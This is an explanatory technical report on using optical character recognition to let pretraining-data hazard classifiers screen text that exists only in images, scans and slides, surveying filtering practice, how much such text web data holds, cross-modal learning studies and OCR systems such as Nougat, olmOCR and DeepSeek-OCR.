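# Reading text in images, slides and scanned pages so that hazard classifiers can screen it

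## Why a text filter cannot see words inside an image

Some developers of large AI models remove weapons-relevant text from their training data before training starts. The filters they use work on characters, so they miss writing that appears only in images, such as screenshots, lecture slides, scanned manuals and photographs of pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can convert this writing into characters for a filter to check. Whether this is a useful safeguard depends on how accurate the software is, how much its errors affect the filter, and how much it costs to process a very large collection of images.

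### What developers filter, and why

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text and images on which a developer first trains a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage at which a model forms its core knowledge, and often the stage that takes the most data and computation. Much of the corpus comes from the web, in amounts that make its contents hard to control. Some of this material contributes more than the rest to dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at helping with harmful biology.

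A model that learns everything and is then trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing it afterwards is difficult. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have been enough to undo earlier safeguards on such models. EleutherAI's companion post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, says that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

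Companies that keep their models' weights private have also studied filtering. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data because they worried it could help people with only basic technical backgrounds. Both this team and O'Brien's trained models from scratch on filtered data and found that filtering reduced hazardous knowledge with little loss elsewhere, though Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

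It is hard to establish how many developers do this for weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but that term covers many practices. OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), specifically mentions "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and adult content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. EleutherAI complains that the companies that do report safety filtering publish neither their methods nor the amount of data they remove. There is a case for pooling the work, since no developer gains from having bioweapon protocols in its corpus, and the Singapore document names filters for them as something competitors could share.

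### What a hazard classifier takes as input

A hazard classifier is a program that scores text for weapons-relevant or similarly dangerous technical content, so that a developer can remove high-scoring text from training. Chen and colleagues ran one on every document in their corpus and removed those that scored above a threshold. Choosing the threshold means trading recall, the share of hazardous items that the filter catches, against precision, the share of caught items that are hazardous. A low threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless chemistry.

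Running a classifier on every document takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a blocklist, a list of terms that flag a document for closer review. They sent a document to the classifier only if it contained at least two listed terms. About nine documents in ten went straight into the training set without being classified.

A blocklist lookup and a text classifier both need a string of characters. The lookup compares one sequence of character codes with another, and the classifier cuts a sequence into short pieces and computes a score from them. The letter "e" has the same code every time it occurs in a text file. An image stores no such code, only a patch of light and dark dots that changes with the font, the size, the lighting and the tilt of the paper, so neither stage has any characters to process.

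Keeping documents by default makes this worse. A pipeline built this way has no category for "could not read". An image that arrives without machine-readable text produces zero matches, just as a harmless document does, so the pipeline keeps it.

### Three forms of the same page

A developer can receive the same page of writing as web text, a born-digital PDF or a scan, and a reader may not notice any difference on screen.

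Web text is easy to extract because an HTML file stores the words as text, with tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links. A program removes the tags and keeps the words.

A born-digital PDF is one that software made from text, for instance by exporting a word-processor file. It normally has a text layer, meaning characters stored in the file that a program can read without looking at the page image. Extracting them in the right order can still be difficult. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), an account of building a training set from web PDFs, describes the format as a series of drawing commands, each of which places a letter, a line or a picture on the page. These commands need not follow the reading order, the sequence in which a person would read the blocks of text. On a two-column page, a program that ignores the layout can read straight across both columns and join unrelated sentences.

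A scanned page is a photograph of a printed page, with no text layer or only an old and unreliable one. The file may contain little more than an instruction to draw one large image. A program that looks for stored characters finds none, which is why Hugging Face reports that plain parsing fails on scanned PDFs. Screenshots and slides saved as pictures have the same problem. A rough test is to open the file in a basic viewer and try to select one sentence with the mouse. If only the whole page can be selected, the words are stored as part of the image.

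A document can also mix machine-readable text with pictures of text. A web article can include a screenshot of a table, and a born-digital slide deck can include a photograph of a book page. The filter then checks most of the document but misses the words in the picture.

### A manual captioned "page 14"

Suppose a university has put an old laboratory safety manual online as scanned images. One page, about 400 words long, explains how to test a fume hood, where to find the eyewash station and which bottles to keep on separate shelves. The only text attached to the image is its caption, "page 14". A caption is the short text that accompanies an image, such as the alt text on a web page that screen readers read aloud for blind users.

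Suppose a developer wants to remove laboratory safety advice, as a harmless stand-in for weapons content. The blocklist contains "eyewash" and "fume hood", and a document with two matches goes to the classifier. If a 400-word page containing both terms were typed out as web text, both would match and the classifier would receive the whole page. If the same page is a scanned image captioned "page 14", a caption-based filter checks only the caption, finds no match and keeps the image. A better classifier would not help, because a page from a cookbook could have the same caption.

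Real captions are often about this thin. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, reports that the captions in large training collections come from alt text, surrounding text and other weak metadata. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group, checked the home pages of a million popular websites and found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had a file name, a word such as "image", a repetition of nearby text or something else equally unhelpful. The 2026 survey found a slight improvement, but more than one image in four still had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Home pages mostly carry logos and product photographs, so these figures are only a loose guide to how people label scanned manuals.

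Captions sometimes repeat the text in an image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Among images that contained text, around 60% had captions that shared at least one exact word with that text. Some captions repeated the text almost in full, but a large proportion shared only a few words with it.

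That result doesn't show how much of an image's text reaches a filter, because Lin and colleagues measured the share of the caption's words that also appear in the image. The relevant measure for a filter is the reverse, the share of the image's words that appear in the caption. If the safety manual page is captioned "page 14" and has those words printed at its foot, their measure gives an overlap of 100%, even though the filter receives only two of the page's 400 words.

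### Optical character recognition

Optical character recognition software identifies the characters in an image of text and writes them out as a string that other programs can search, store or score.

Hate speech researchers already use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text that a filter would otherwise miss. Hateful memes often carry their message in words printed over a picture. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) used an OCR tool to extract those words and added them to the text of the post so that later filtering steps could act on them. The tool failed on some images, which were left out of the dataset. That loss is tolerable when collecting memes for a benchmark, but a developer screening a training corpus would have to decide whether to keep or remove unreadable pages.

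Reading mistakes are less obvious than outright failures. The usual measure is the character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of characters in the true text. If the software reads "eyewash" as "eyevvash", correcting it takes one substitution and one deletion, so the error rate for that seven-letter word is 2/7, or about 29%.

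Newer OCR systems are often vision-language models that transcribe a whole page at once, and they make their own kinds of errors. They can hallucinate fluent text that is not on the page, or get stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same words until something stops them. Hugging Face encountered both problems.

### The text route and the pixel route

OCR is an extra job for the developer only on the pixel route, where the model gets the page as an image. On the text route, the developer already converts the page to text before training.

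In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same collection of scientific PDFs by two routes, one using text and the other using pixels. For the text route, they used document-parsing software to extract roughly 80 billion tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. For the pixel route, they rendered each page as an image, discarded the blank regions and cut the rest into patches, which gave about 20 billion visual tokens. The model then learned to predict a numerical description of the next patch from the patches before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Both routes improved the models' performance on written science questions, and the pixel route did not require extracting the words.

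On the text route, the recognised text already exists, so the developer only has to run the hazard classifier on it after the conversion. The filter and the model also use the same transcript, so if the OCR software skips a paragraph, the filter can't check it but the model doesn't train on it either.

Training on page images doesn't require extracted text, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a large scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the lack of an OCR step as one of the method's advantages. A developer who wants to screen these pages therefore has to add OCR just for screening. OCR mistakes are also more serious than when a model trains on extracted text, because a paragraph the software skips is still in the image and the model still trains on it.

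*Intern-S2-Preview* combines page images with a second dataset in which OCR software supplies the text blocks, while tables, displayed equations and figures stay in place as cropped images. A table in that dataset is therefore still an image, even though the paragraphs around it are text.

Developers who train on page images sometimes already have a transcript. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) describes a pool of more than 1.5 million PDFs, including technical manuals. The researchers rendered the pages as images for training and also ran an OCR model over them to create reading exercises. Meta had earlier extracted the text in training images and appended it to the captions, because this made the model better at understanding documents (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In such cases the OCR is already done, and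 screening only requires running the classifier. A developer who renders born-digital PDFs as images can often skip OCR too, by keeping the original files and screening their text layers. For scans and screenshots, the only way to get the words is to read the image.

Casper and colleagues list the extension of data curation to other modalities, meaning kinds of data such as images, among the field's open problems. For OCR to provide that extension, five conditions must hold:

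1. Text that exists only as pixels is present in training data in quantity.
2. Models learn from it.
3. OCR recovers it.
4. The hazard classifier judges the recovered text correctly.
5. The cost is bearable.

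## How much training data holds text only as pixels, and whether models learn from it

There is good evidence that text stored only as pixels is common in the data developers train on. The evidence that models learn facts from this text is weaker, and some evidence suggests that they don't.

### Scanned PDFs

Hugging Face had to separate scanned PDFs from the rest to build FinePDFs, so its records include a count of the scanned ones. The files came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. PDFs are only about 0.6% of the files in recent crawls, but they are often long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals.

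Many of Common Crawl's archived PDFs are incomplete because it used to cut files off at 1 MB. In one 2023 crawl, this affected 25.6% of PDFs but only about 2% of HTML files. Hugging Face tried to re-download 303 million truncated files and recovered 137 million usable ones. After removing corrupted files and exact duplicates, it had 1.29 billion PDFs. A small classifier selected 368.8 million of these, or 29%, for OCR. The other 918.5 million went through software that extracts the characters stored in the file, which takes less compute.

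Scans probably make up less than 29% of web PDFs, because Hugging Face tuned the classifier to miss as few scans as its budget allowed and accepted more false alarms. The files it labelled while developing the classifier suggest a lower overall share. Of these, 144 of 1,388 complete PDFs (10%) and 83 of 232 truncated ones (36%) needed OCR. If the labelled files are typical, weighting the two rates by the number of complete and re-downloaded files gives about 13%, or roughly 170 million PDFs. The truncated files that nobody could recover probably included many more scans. Counting whole files also misses screenshots and photographed pages inside PDFs that otherwise have a good text layer.

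After further cleaning and deduplication, the finished corpus has about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents and 1,733 languages. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) dates its release to September 2025. The post that gives the file counts is dated January 2025, but the year is almost certainly an error for 2026, because the post cites work from December 2025 and the PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) lists the post under 6 January 2026.

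FinePDFs used OCR to convert its scanned pages to text, so a text filter can check them. About 14% of the files sent to OCR failed at that stage and are not in the dataset.

These counts say little about what the scans contain. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, used GPT-4o to sort 707 pages from web PDFs by type:

| Document type | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Academic | 60% |
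| Brochure | 12% |
| Legal | 11% |
| Table | 6% |
| Diagram | 5% |
| Slideshow | 2% |
| Other | 4% |

The slideshow figure is based on about 14 pages. The sample also excludes non-English documents, fillable forms and files with very little text. More importantly, Poznanski and colleagues describe their web PDFs as born-digital, unlike a separate set of 5,601 scanned public-domain books. Scanned web PDFs could contain a quite different mix of documents.

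A large academic share is a reason to screen PDFs carefully, because hazard classifiers look for technical content. But most technical writing is harmless, and many PDFs aren't technical. Hugging Face found that its largest sources included many government, legal and scientific sites, and one site that contributed hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. Neither team measured how much hazardous material its PDFs contained.

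### Words in web images

Lin and colleagues found text in 1.08 billion of 1.99 billion images (54.6%) from LAION-2B, the public collection of captioned web images. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged 500 LAION images by eye, and the categories with text add up to 49.6%. *Less is More* (2023) reports text in about 40% of the images in a training set of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs.

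Much of this text is missing from the captions. In LAION-2B, about 420 million images contain text that shares no exact word with the caption. Maini and colleagues used a looser test, matching by meaning instead of exact words. They found text unrelated to the caption, such as a website name, in 9.8% of images. In another 20.7%, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as with many book covers.

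Captions on the wider web probably repeat even less of the text, because LAION includes only pairs that scored well on CLIP, a model that rates how closely an image and a caption match. CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat words in the picture. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they erased randomly chosen areas instead.

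*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that the builders of LAION and a similar collection, DataComp, also took only images that had alt text. A scanned page without alt text would therefore not have entered either collection, but it could still enter a corpus that takes whole web pages or PDFs.

The 54.6% share is too high for hazard screening because it counts images whose only text is a shop sign or a logo. A usable technical procedure takes more than a few words. Lin and colleagues mention that only about 2% of LAION-2B images, or about 40 million, show more than 100 separate words. That figure is more relevant to screening, but it is a rough estimate because their text-recognition software performed poorly on crowded images. The text-heavy groups in their data included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and PowerPoint slides.

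All of these image counts date from 2023 and describe public collections, so they don't show what developers train on today. Since then, developers have had reasons both to remove text-heavy images and to seek them out. Maini and colleagues wanted models to learn what objects look like, so their method drops images that match their captions only through text. They found that these images hurt training as much as mislabelled ones. *Less is More* tested removing every image with text, which cut its training set from 1.1 billion pairs to 0.7 billion, and also tested blurring the text.

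Developers need the text of documents to train a model to read them. Google ran OCR over all of WebLI, the web image collection it built for its 2022 PaLI model. The builders of the 2025 Multimodal Textbook corpus, which is drawn from teaching videos, ran OCR on the frames, where a lecturer's slides would appear. MINT-1T, a 2024 corpus, mixes text and images from web pages and PDFs in one sequence.

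### Reading a page and learning from it

A vision-language model can read a page that a user attaches to a prompt. To use the page's contents later without the page, the model must have learned them during training, which means they must have affected its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training-data filters can affect only this learning, not the reading of attached pages, where a user who attaches a dangerous manual already has it.

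A model can't learn a sentence from pixels it can't read, so reading ability roughly limits what it can learn from images of text. Current models read well but not perfectly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) examines the gap in performance between giving a model text and giving it the same text as an image. *Found but Not Read* (2026) gave six models 16 page images per question, then the same images with 16 relevant passages added as text. The added text raised accuracy for every model on both tasks, although the words were already in the images. Some of the gain may have come from choosing the passages closest to the question, which also shows a model where to look.

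### Training on scientific pages

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of page images with parsed text, introduced earlier, comes closest to testing whether models learn from writing they see only as pixels. Besides the scientific PDFs, both versions of each model trained on the same set of about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Both then went through the same fine-tuning on example answers and took tests without images.

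The Qwen 3.5 model scored 79.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on page images and 76.2 after training on parsed text. On the broader MMLU-Pro exam, it scored 85.1 and 83.9, respectively. Zhang and colleagues found that training on page images led to higher scores than training on parsed text on all four text benchmarks they used, and with three other models, two of which were language-only before this training.

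Training on page images can therefore improve answers given in plain text, but it is less clear that the models learned facts from the words on the pages. The benchmarks consist of general science and reasoning questions, and none of them tests for a fact that appeared only in those PDFs. Training on the parsed text also unexpectedly left Qwen 3.5 below its starting GPQA score of 77.8, which accounts for part of the page images' lead on that benchmark.

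The main results also don't isolate the effect of the ordinary text, because they compare both versions with the starting model but not with a model trained on the ordinary text alone. The lead over parsed text was largest on test questions with many figures, equations and tables, and it disappeared on questions that were mostly prose. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit comes from visual content that text extraction loses. The tie on prose could mean that the models learned equally well from words in either form, or that most of what helped on those questions came from the ordinary text and the PDFs added little in either form.

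There is some evidence that training on page images makes a model represent a page and its text more similarly. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen 3.5's representations of the image and the text in 100 pairs from scientific documents, before and after this training. The average similarity rose from 0.63 to 0.91, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. Greater similarity should make it easier for the model to use knowledge gained from page images when working with text, and vice versa. But this is an average over whole documents, and it doesn't show that the model can recall a particular sentence.

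### Facts shown only in pictures

In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 350 facts about a fictional world and showed each one in about 25 pictures. The captions named the person or object but left out the fact. For example, a caption might ask for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, while only the picture showed the number 10. The researchers trained three models that can generate both text and images to produce the pictures from the captions, then asked them in text, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?"

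Two of the seven kinds of fact, jersey numbers and book titles, were written in the picture. The table shows how often each model drew them correctly and how often it stated them correctly in text.

| Model | Number, drawn | Number, stated | Title, drawn | Title, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 4% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| GLM-Omni | 72% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 88% | 0% | 78% | 0% |

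The grading was slightly more lenient for drawings, because a drawn title counted as correct with up to three wrong characters. That can't explain a gap this large, and jersey numbers had to match exactly in both tests.

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the models to connect the two by adding written questions and answers about half of the people and objects, and tested them on the other half. The models scored 72% on jersey numbers and between 76% and 96% on titles for the half covered in writing, but 0% on both for the other half. Other kinds of fact transferred better. After training that combined drawing and answering in a single response, two of the models named the shape of an unfamiliar badge 64% and 84% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

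A model that scored 0% in text could still have learned something from images. When Li and colleagues let those models draw a picture first and reason from it, the share of correct jersey numbers rose from 0% to between 4% and 36%, depending on the model, but the score for titles stayed at 0%. A developer who tests a model only with written questions could therefore underestimate what it has learned from images.

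Other studies have found similar gaps. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained models to draw faces and invented visual concepts, then asked them to describe what they had learned. It also asked easy control questions, and concluded that damage from training to the models' ability to answer could not fully explain their failures. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) found that knowledge added in one form, such as text alone, does not readily carry over to another.

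These results are only a loose guide to scanned manuals. In Li and colleagues' experiment the model had to produce the pictures, whereas it would usually only read a scanned page. A jersey number also appears with almost no context, while a manual explains its subject over many sentences and may repeat things the model has already seen as text elsewhere.

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) did use images as input. They trained Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, to name 100 fictional people from their portraits, and then asked it to name the same people from written descriptions. The learning transferred, but accuracy dropped noticeably. Transfer in this direction was still better than from descriptions to portraits. Larger models and more varied portraits raised accuracy overall but did not improve the rate of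 transfer. Extra training on matching images and captions of the same kind did improve it.

The portraits contained no writing, though, and the model had the correct name as text throughout training. It had to carry over a person's appearance, so the experiment can't show what happens when the fact itself exists only as pixels.

Wen and colleagues also tried to make the model forget names by retraining it with different ones. This worked less well when the retraining used a different form from the one in which the model had learned the original names. If that holds for hazardous knowledge, a developer who misses a scanned page before training may not be able to remove what the model learned from it by retraining on text alone.

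A simple, direct test would be to write a manual full of invented facts, train a model on images of its pages without a transcript, and then ask the model about those facts in plain text. None of these experiments did that, so it remains uncertain how much a model would learn from a scanned manual.

What a model learns from text in images probably depends on what it is trained to produce. If it has to write out the page, or a caption with the page's text appended as in Meta's Llama 3, it is trained on the words themselves and can learn them much as it would from an ordinary document. If it only has to predict visual features or draw the page, it may retain much of the content in a form it can't easily put into words. The risk is therefore clearest for page images that come with transcripts, which are also the easiest to screen.

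## How a page image is turned into text

Software can recover the text of a page in three ways. It can read the characters stored in the file, divide the page into blocks and extract each block separately, or give an image of the whole page to a model that writes out the text. Optical character recognition (OCR) needs far more computation than reading stored characters, so a developer with a large corpus also needs a way to decide which files to run it on.

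### Reading the text layer

A PDF's text layer stores glyphs, the drawn shapes of single characters, and their positions. Poznanski and colleagues show how a PDF stores the title of their own paper, which begins with "olmOCR". Each of the six letters has its own entry, which gives its font, size and position on the page. The "o" starts 70.9 units across, the "l" 86.5 and the "m" 93.6, all at the same height. The entries don't mark the letters as one word or the word as part of a title.

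An extraction program has to infer the words and layout from the positions of the letters. Letters that almost touch probably belong to one word, large type suggests a heading, and lines that sit close together probably belong to the same column. These rules often fail on complicated pages. Livathinos, Auer and colleagues (2025) report in *Docling*, an account of IBM's open-source document converter, that some common PDF libraries merged text from distant parts of the page or from different table columns.

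Hugging Face found PDFs with a tab, a carriage return and a non-breaking space where an ordinary space belonged, and could not work out why. A blocklist entry for "fume hood" with an ordinary space would not match the term in such a file unless the developer cleaned up the spacing first.

When the text layer is reliable, extracting the text directly is fast and requires no character recognition, but it doesn't work on scans.

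### Dividing the page into blocks

Pipeline systems use several small models, each with its own job. Docling converts a PDF in five steps:

1. A parser collects the stored text with its coordinates and renders each page as an image. If the input is already an image, Docling treats it as a scanned PDF.
2. A layout detector draws boxes on the page image and labels each one as a paragraph, heading, caption, figure, table or other element. Docling removes overlapping boxes and then gathers the stored text that falls inside each remaining box.
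3. A model called TableFormer predicts the rows and columns of each table from a cropped image. Docling then puts the stored text into the predicted cells, so TableFormer doesn't have to read the words and can work in any language.
4. An OCR program, either EasyOCR or Tesseract, reads scanned pages and any pictures embedded in a page.
5. Docling assembles the results, corrects the reading order and matches figures with their captions.

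This design is unlikely to invent paragraphs, because every word comes from the file or from OCR. Livathinos and colleagues argue that it therefore avoids the risk of false content, but the OCR program can still misread words. Mistakes also carry forward from one step to the next. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, that if layout analysis misses a region, the later assembly step can't recover its text.

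The 2024 version of MinerU, another open-source converter, has a similar design to Docling. According to Hugging Face, both use a small model to find layout blocks, match the stored text to those blocks and use specialised extractors for elements such as tables. Newer versions of MinerU use a vision-language model instead.

### Nougat, a whole-page model for science

A single end-to-end model can replace these steps, taking an image of the page and writing out its text, including headings, tables and formulas. For scientific papers, this approach began with Meta's *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to recover mathematics, something existing OCR programs handled badly. A program that reads line by line treats an exponent like the text beside it, so "x²" can come out as "x2".

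Nougat's encoder turns the page image into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe parts of the page, and its decoder writes text from those vectors. Before encoding, software renders the page at 96 dots per inch, crops the margins, and resizes and pads the image to 896 by 672 pixels. This is a low resolution for a dense page. A US letter page at 96 dots per inch is 1,056 pixels tall before cropping.

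The encoder is a Swin Transformer, a neural network that splits the image into fixed-size windows and combines information within and across them. The decoder follows the design of mBART, a multilingual language model. It generates one token at a time, up to 4,096 per page, and always selects the token with the highest predicted probability. The model has 350 million parameters, though a version with 250 million performed about as well.

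Each token depends on the image and on the tokens already written. This lets the model use context to fill in a blurred word, but it can also lead to hallucinated text and repetition loops.

Training Nougat required page images paired with correct text, and its developers knew of no such dataset. They built one from arXiv, a repository of research papers where many authors deposit their LaTeX source (the code from which software typesets a paper) along with the PDF. They collected 1,748,201 papers and converted the source to a simpler markup with standardised formulas and tables.

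LaTeX chooses the page breaks when it produces the PDF, so the source doesn't show which text belongs on which page. The team therefore trained a simple word-based classifier on the lines in the PDF's text layer, using the page numbers as labels, and used it to predict a page for each paragraph of the source.

Ideally the predictions would go up in steps, such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, but in practice some were wrong. To place the break between page *i* and the next page, the team measured how mixed the predictions were in any stretch of paragraphs from *a* to *b*:

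$$G_{[a,b]}(i) = (b-a)\left(1 - p_{[a,b]}^2(i) - p_{[a,b]}^2(i+1)\right)$$

Here *p(i)* is the share of paragraphs in the stretch that the classifier assigned to page *i*. A stretch assigned entirely to one of the two pages scores 0. The best break gives the lowest total score for the stretches before and after it. Suppose the predictions for six paragraphs are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. A break after the fourth paragraph gives a total of 1.5, and every other position gives at least 2.4, so the stray 2 near the start doesn't move the break.

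To find the exact position of each break, the team then compared the source around it with the last sentences of one PDF page and the first sentences of the next. They kept a page only if its two breaks had an average matching score of at least 0.9 out of 1, and about 47% of pages passed. The final dataset had about 7.5 million pages from arXiv.

**Imitating scans.** This matching needs a good text layer, so nearly all of Nougat's training pages were born-digital. To prepare the model for scans, the team randomly thickened or thinned the strokes in the training images, added noise and blur, compressed the images and warped the pages. The first phase of training also included about 447,000 pages from an archive of industry documents, paired with existing OCR output, to teach the model basic reading of scans.

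The team also replaced random tokens in the training text because they had noticed that repetition loops usually began after a mistake. Training with these wrong tokens made the loops less common.

Nougat did noticeably worse on scans of old textbooks than on born-digital pages. Nearly all of its training text was in English, and on pages in non-Latin scripts it immediately began repeating the same text in a loop. It would therefore be a poor choice for screening scans from the whole web.

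### What has replaced Nougat

In their survey, Li and colleagues treat Nougat as a compact forerunner of current systems, most of which build on pretrained vision-language models. In these models, an encoder turns the image into visual tokens, a small network converts the tokens into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. The language model has already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it starts with a much wider vocabulary and often more languages.

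Many earlier vision encoders were built to recognise objects and scenes, and worked on images only 224 to 384 pixels across. Shrinking a page to that size could lose small characters and thin table lines. Newer systems process the page at its original resolution or cut it into tiles.

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 can also transcribe a page when asked. The best of them score within the range of specialised systems on OmniDocBench, a widely used test of page conversion, but much smaller specialised models often match or beat them.

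### olmOCR

The Allen Institute for AI released olmOCR, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, in February 2025. Its first version received both the page image and the PDF's text layer. Poznanski and colleagues reasoned that most PDFs are born-digital, so a model that uses only the image ignores correct characters already in the file.

In a method called document anchoring, a program extracts the page's text blocks and pictures with their positions. It adds a selection of them, up to 6,000 characters in total, to the model's prompt alongside the page image. The stored text helps the model identify the characters, and the image shows how the blocks fit together.

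The team trained olmOCR on the output of a larger model, a method called distillation. They chose GPT-4o as the larger model after comparing several candidates by eye on a small set of difficult pages. GPT-4o mini produced too much text that wasn't on the page, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost too much, and Gemini often returned no transcript because the text was too similar to its training data.

GPT-4o received the anchoring text and an image of each page, with the longer side at 2,048 pixels. It had to record the language, the orientation and whether the page contained tables before transcribing anything, which the team believed made it consider the whole page. It could also return no text, so that it wouldn't describe a photograph when there was nothing to transcribe.

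olmOCR is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, trained on GPT-4o's transcripts of 266,135 pages. The training treated these transcripts as the correct answers, so olmOCR could learn GPT-4o's mistakes too.

When GPT-4o received only the page image, it tended to complete unfinished sentences and to invent text where the image was unclear. Anchoring made both errors much less common. But a scan normally has no text layer to use as an anchor, so the pages that most need OCR lack this protection. The team reports that olmOCR still performs well on scans.

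olmOCR also handles some failures automatically. If the model reports that a page is sideways, the software rotates it and tries again. If the output gets stuck in a repetition loop, the software retries and eventually falls back on the text layer. For a scan without one, this last step would produce an empty page.

Newer versions no longer use anchoring. Poznanski and colleagues mark the anchor-text setting as "not used for new models" in the software's current help text.

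**Training with tests.** In *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) describe olmOCR 2, released in October 2025. They trained a newer Qwen model on 267,962 pages that GPT-4.1 had transcribed. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Scoring the attempts requires knowing what is on the page. The team chose 2,186 pages with difficult content, such as mathematics, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write an HTML page that closely imitated each one. Claude analysed the layout, wrote a first version, then compared the rendered result with the original and improved the HTML.

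Because the HTML contains the exact text, a program could generate 30,381 tests from it. The tests check, for example, whether a phrase is present, whether sentences are in the right order, whether table cells have the right neighbours and whether a formula displays correctly. The model wrote 28 transcripts of each page, and the main score for each transcript was the share of tests it passed.

This method still works when Claude misreads a word on the original page, because the same wrong word appears in both the new page image and the tests. The team repeated the training six times with different random seeds and averaged the weights of the resulting models.

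### Other systems from 2025 and 2026

Developers have continued to build whole-page models, and have also combined them with the older idea of finding the blocks first.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a whole-page model built to test how far an image can compress text. Its encoder cuts a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches. A network of 80 million parameters compares each patch only with others in the same window, which saves memory. A compressor then reduces the resulting 4,096 tokens to 256, and a network of 300 million parameters compares all of these with one another. For larger pages, such as newspapers, the model also processes tiles cut from the image.

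The decoder has 3 billion parameters but uses only about 570 million at a time. The training data included 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages. For most pages, the team used the text layer as the correct answer, and for 4 million pages in Chinese and English they used more detailed labels from layout and OCR models. They also rendered charts, chemical formulas and geometric figures to train the model to convert these to text.

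With so few tokens for each page, the decoder may have to rely heavily on context. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when they altered sentences and words so that context no longer helped. Traditional pipelines were much less affected. Relying on context could matter for technical pages, because unusual names and quantities are harder to guess from the surrounding words.

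PaddleOCR-VL, a system from Baidu, first finds the blocks on a page and then gives each one to a vision-language model. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose this design because models that read a whole page at once can put text in the wrong order or invent it, especially on pages with several columns or a mixture of text and pictures.

A detector finds and labels the blocks on the page, and a small network then works out their reading order. For every pair of blocks, the network estimates which comes first, and the system combines these estimates into a single order. Software cuts out each block and sends it to a model with 0.9 billion parameters, which can transcribe text, tables and formulas and convert charts to tables. The model supports 109 languages.

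The team needed more than 30 million training examples. For much of this data, an older pipeline made a first transcript, and larger vision-language models improved it using the original image. The team then removed examples with invented text.

MinerU2.5, from September 2025, uses one model of 1.2 billion parameters for both layout detection and text recognition. According to Li and colleagues, it finds the layout on a reduced image of the page, then reads each block from a full-resolution crop. Its successor, MinerU2.5-Pro, keeps the architecture and adds training on difficult examples.

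An earlier model, dots.ocr, predicted the layout and text of a whole page in a single pass. *Multimodal OCR* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to graphics with **dots.mocr**, which turns text and drawings together into text-based code. Li and colleagues' survey lists SVG among dots.mocr's output formats. An SVG file describes a drawing as shapes and can store its labels as characters, so dots.mocr could make the words in a diagram available to a text filter.

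**OvisOCR3**, Alibaba's whole-page model from October 2026, has only 0.8 billion parameters. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a single model that can convert pages, read text in photographs, extract fields from forms, describe figures and join tables that continue across pages. After two rounds of training on examples, the team trained five larger models as teachers, one for each kind of task. The small model wrote its own answers, and the relevant teacher's predictions guided it at each token. Reinforcement learning then improved it on all five kinds of task.

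OvisOCR3 and a two-stage system of similar size are both near the top of OmniDocBench (*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, 2026), so it is not yet clear which design is better.

| System | Date | Method | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat | August 2023 | Whole page | 350 million |
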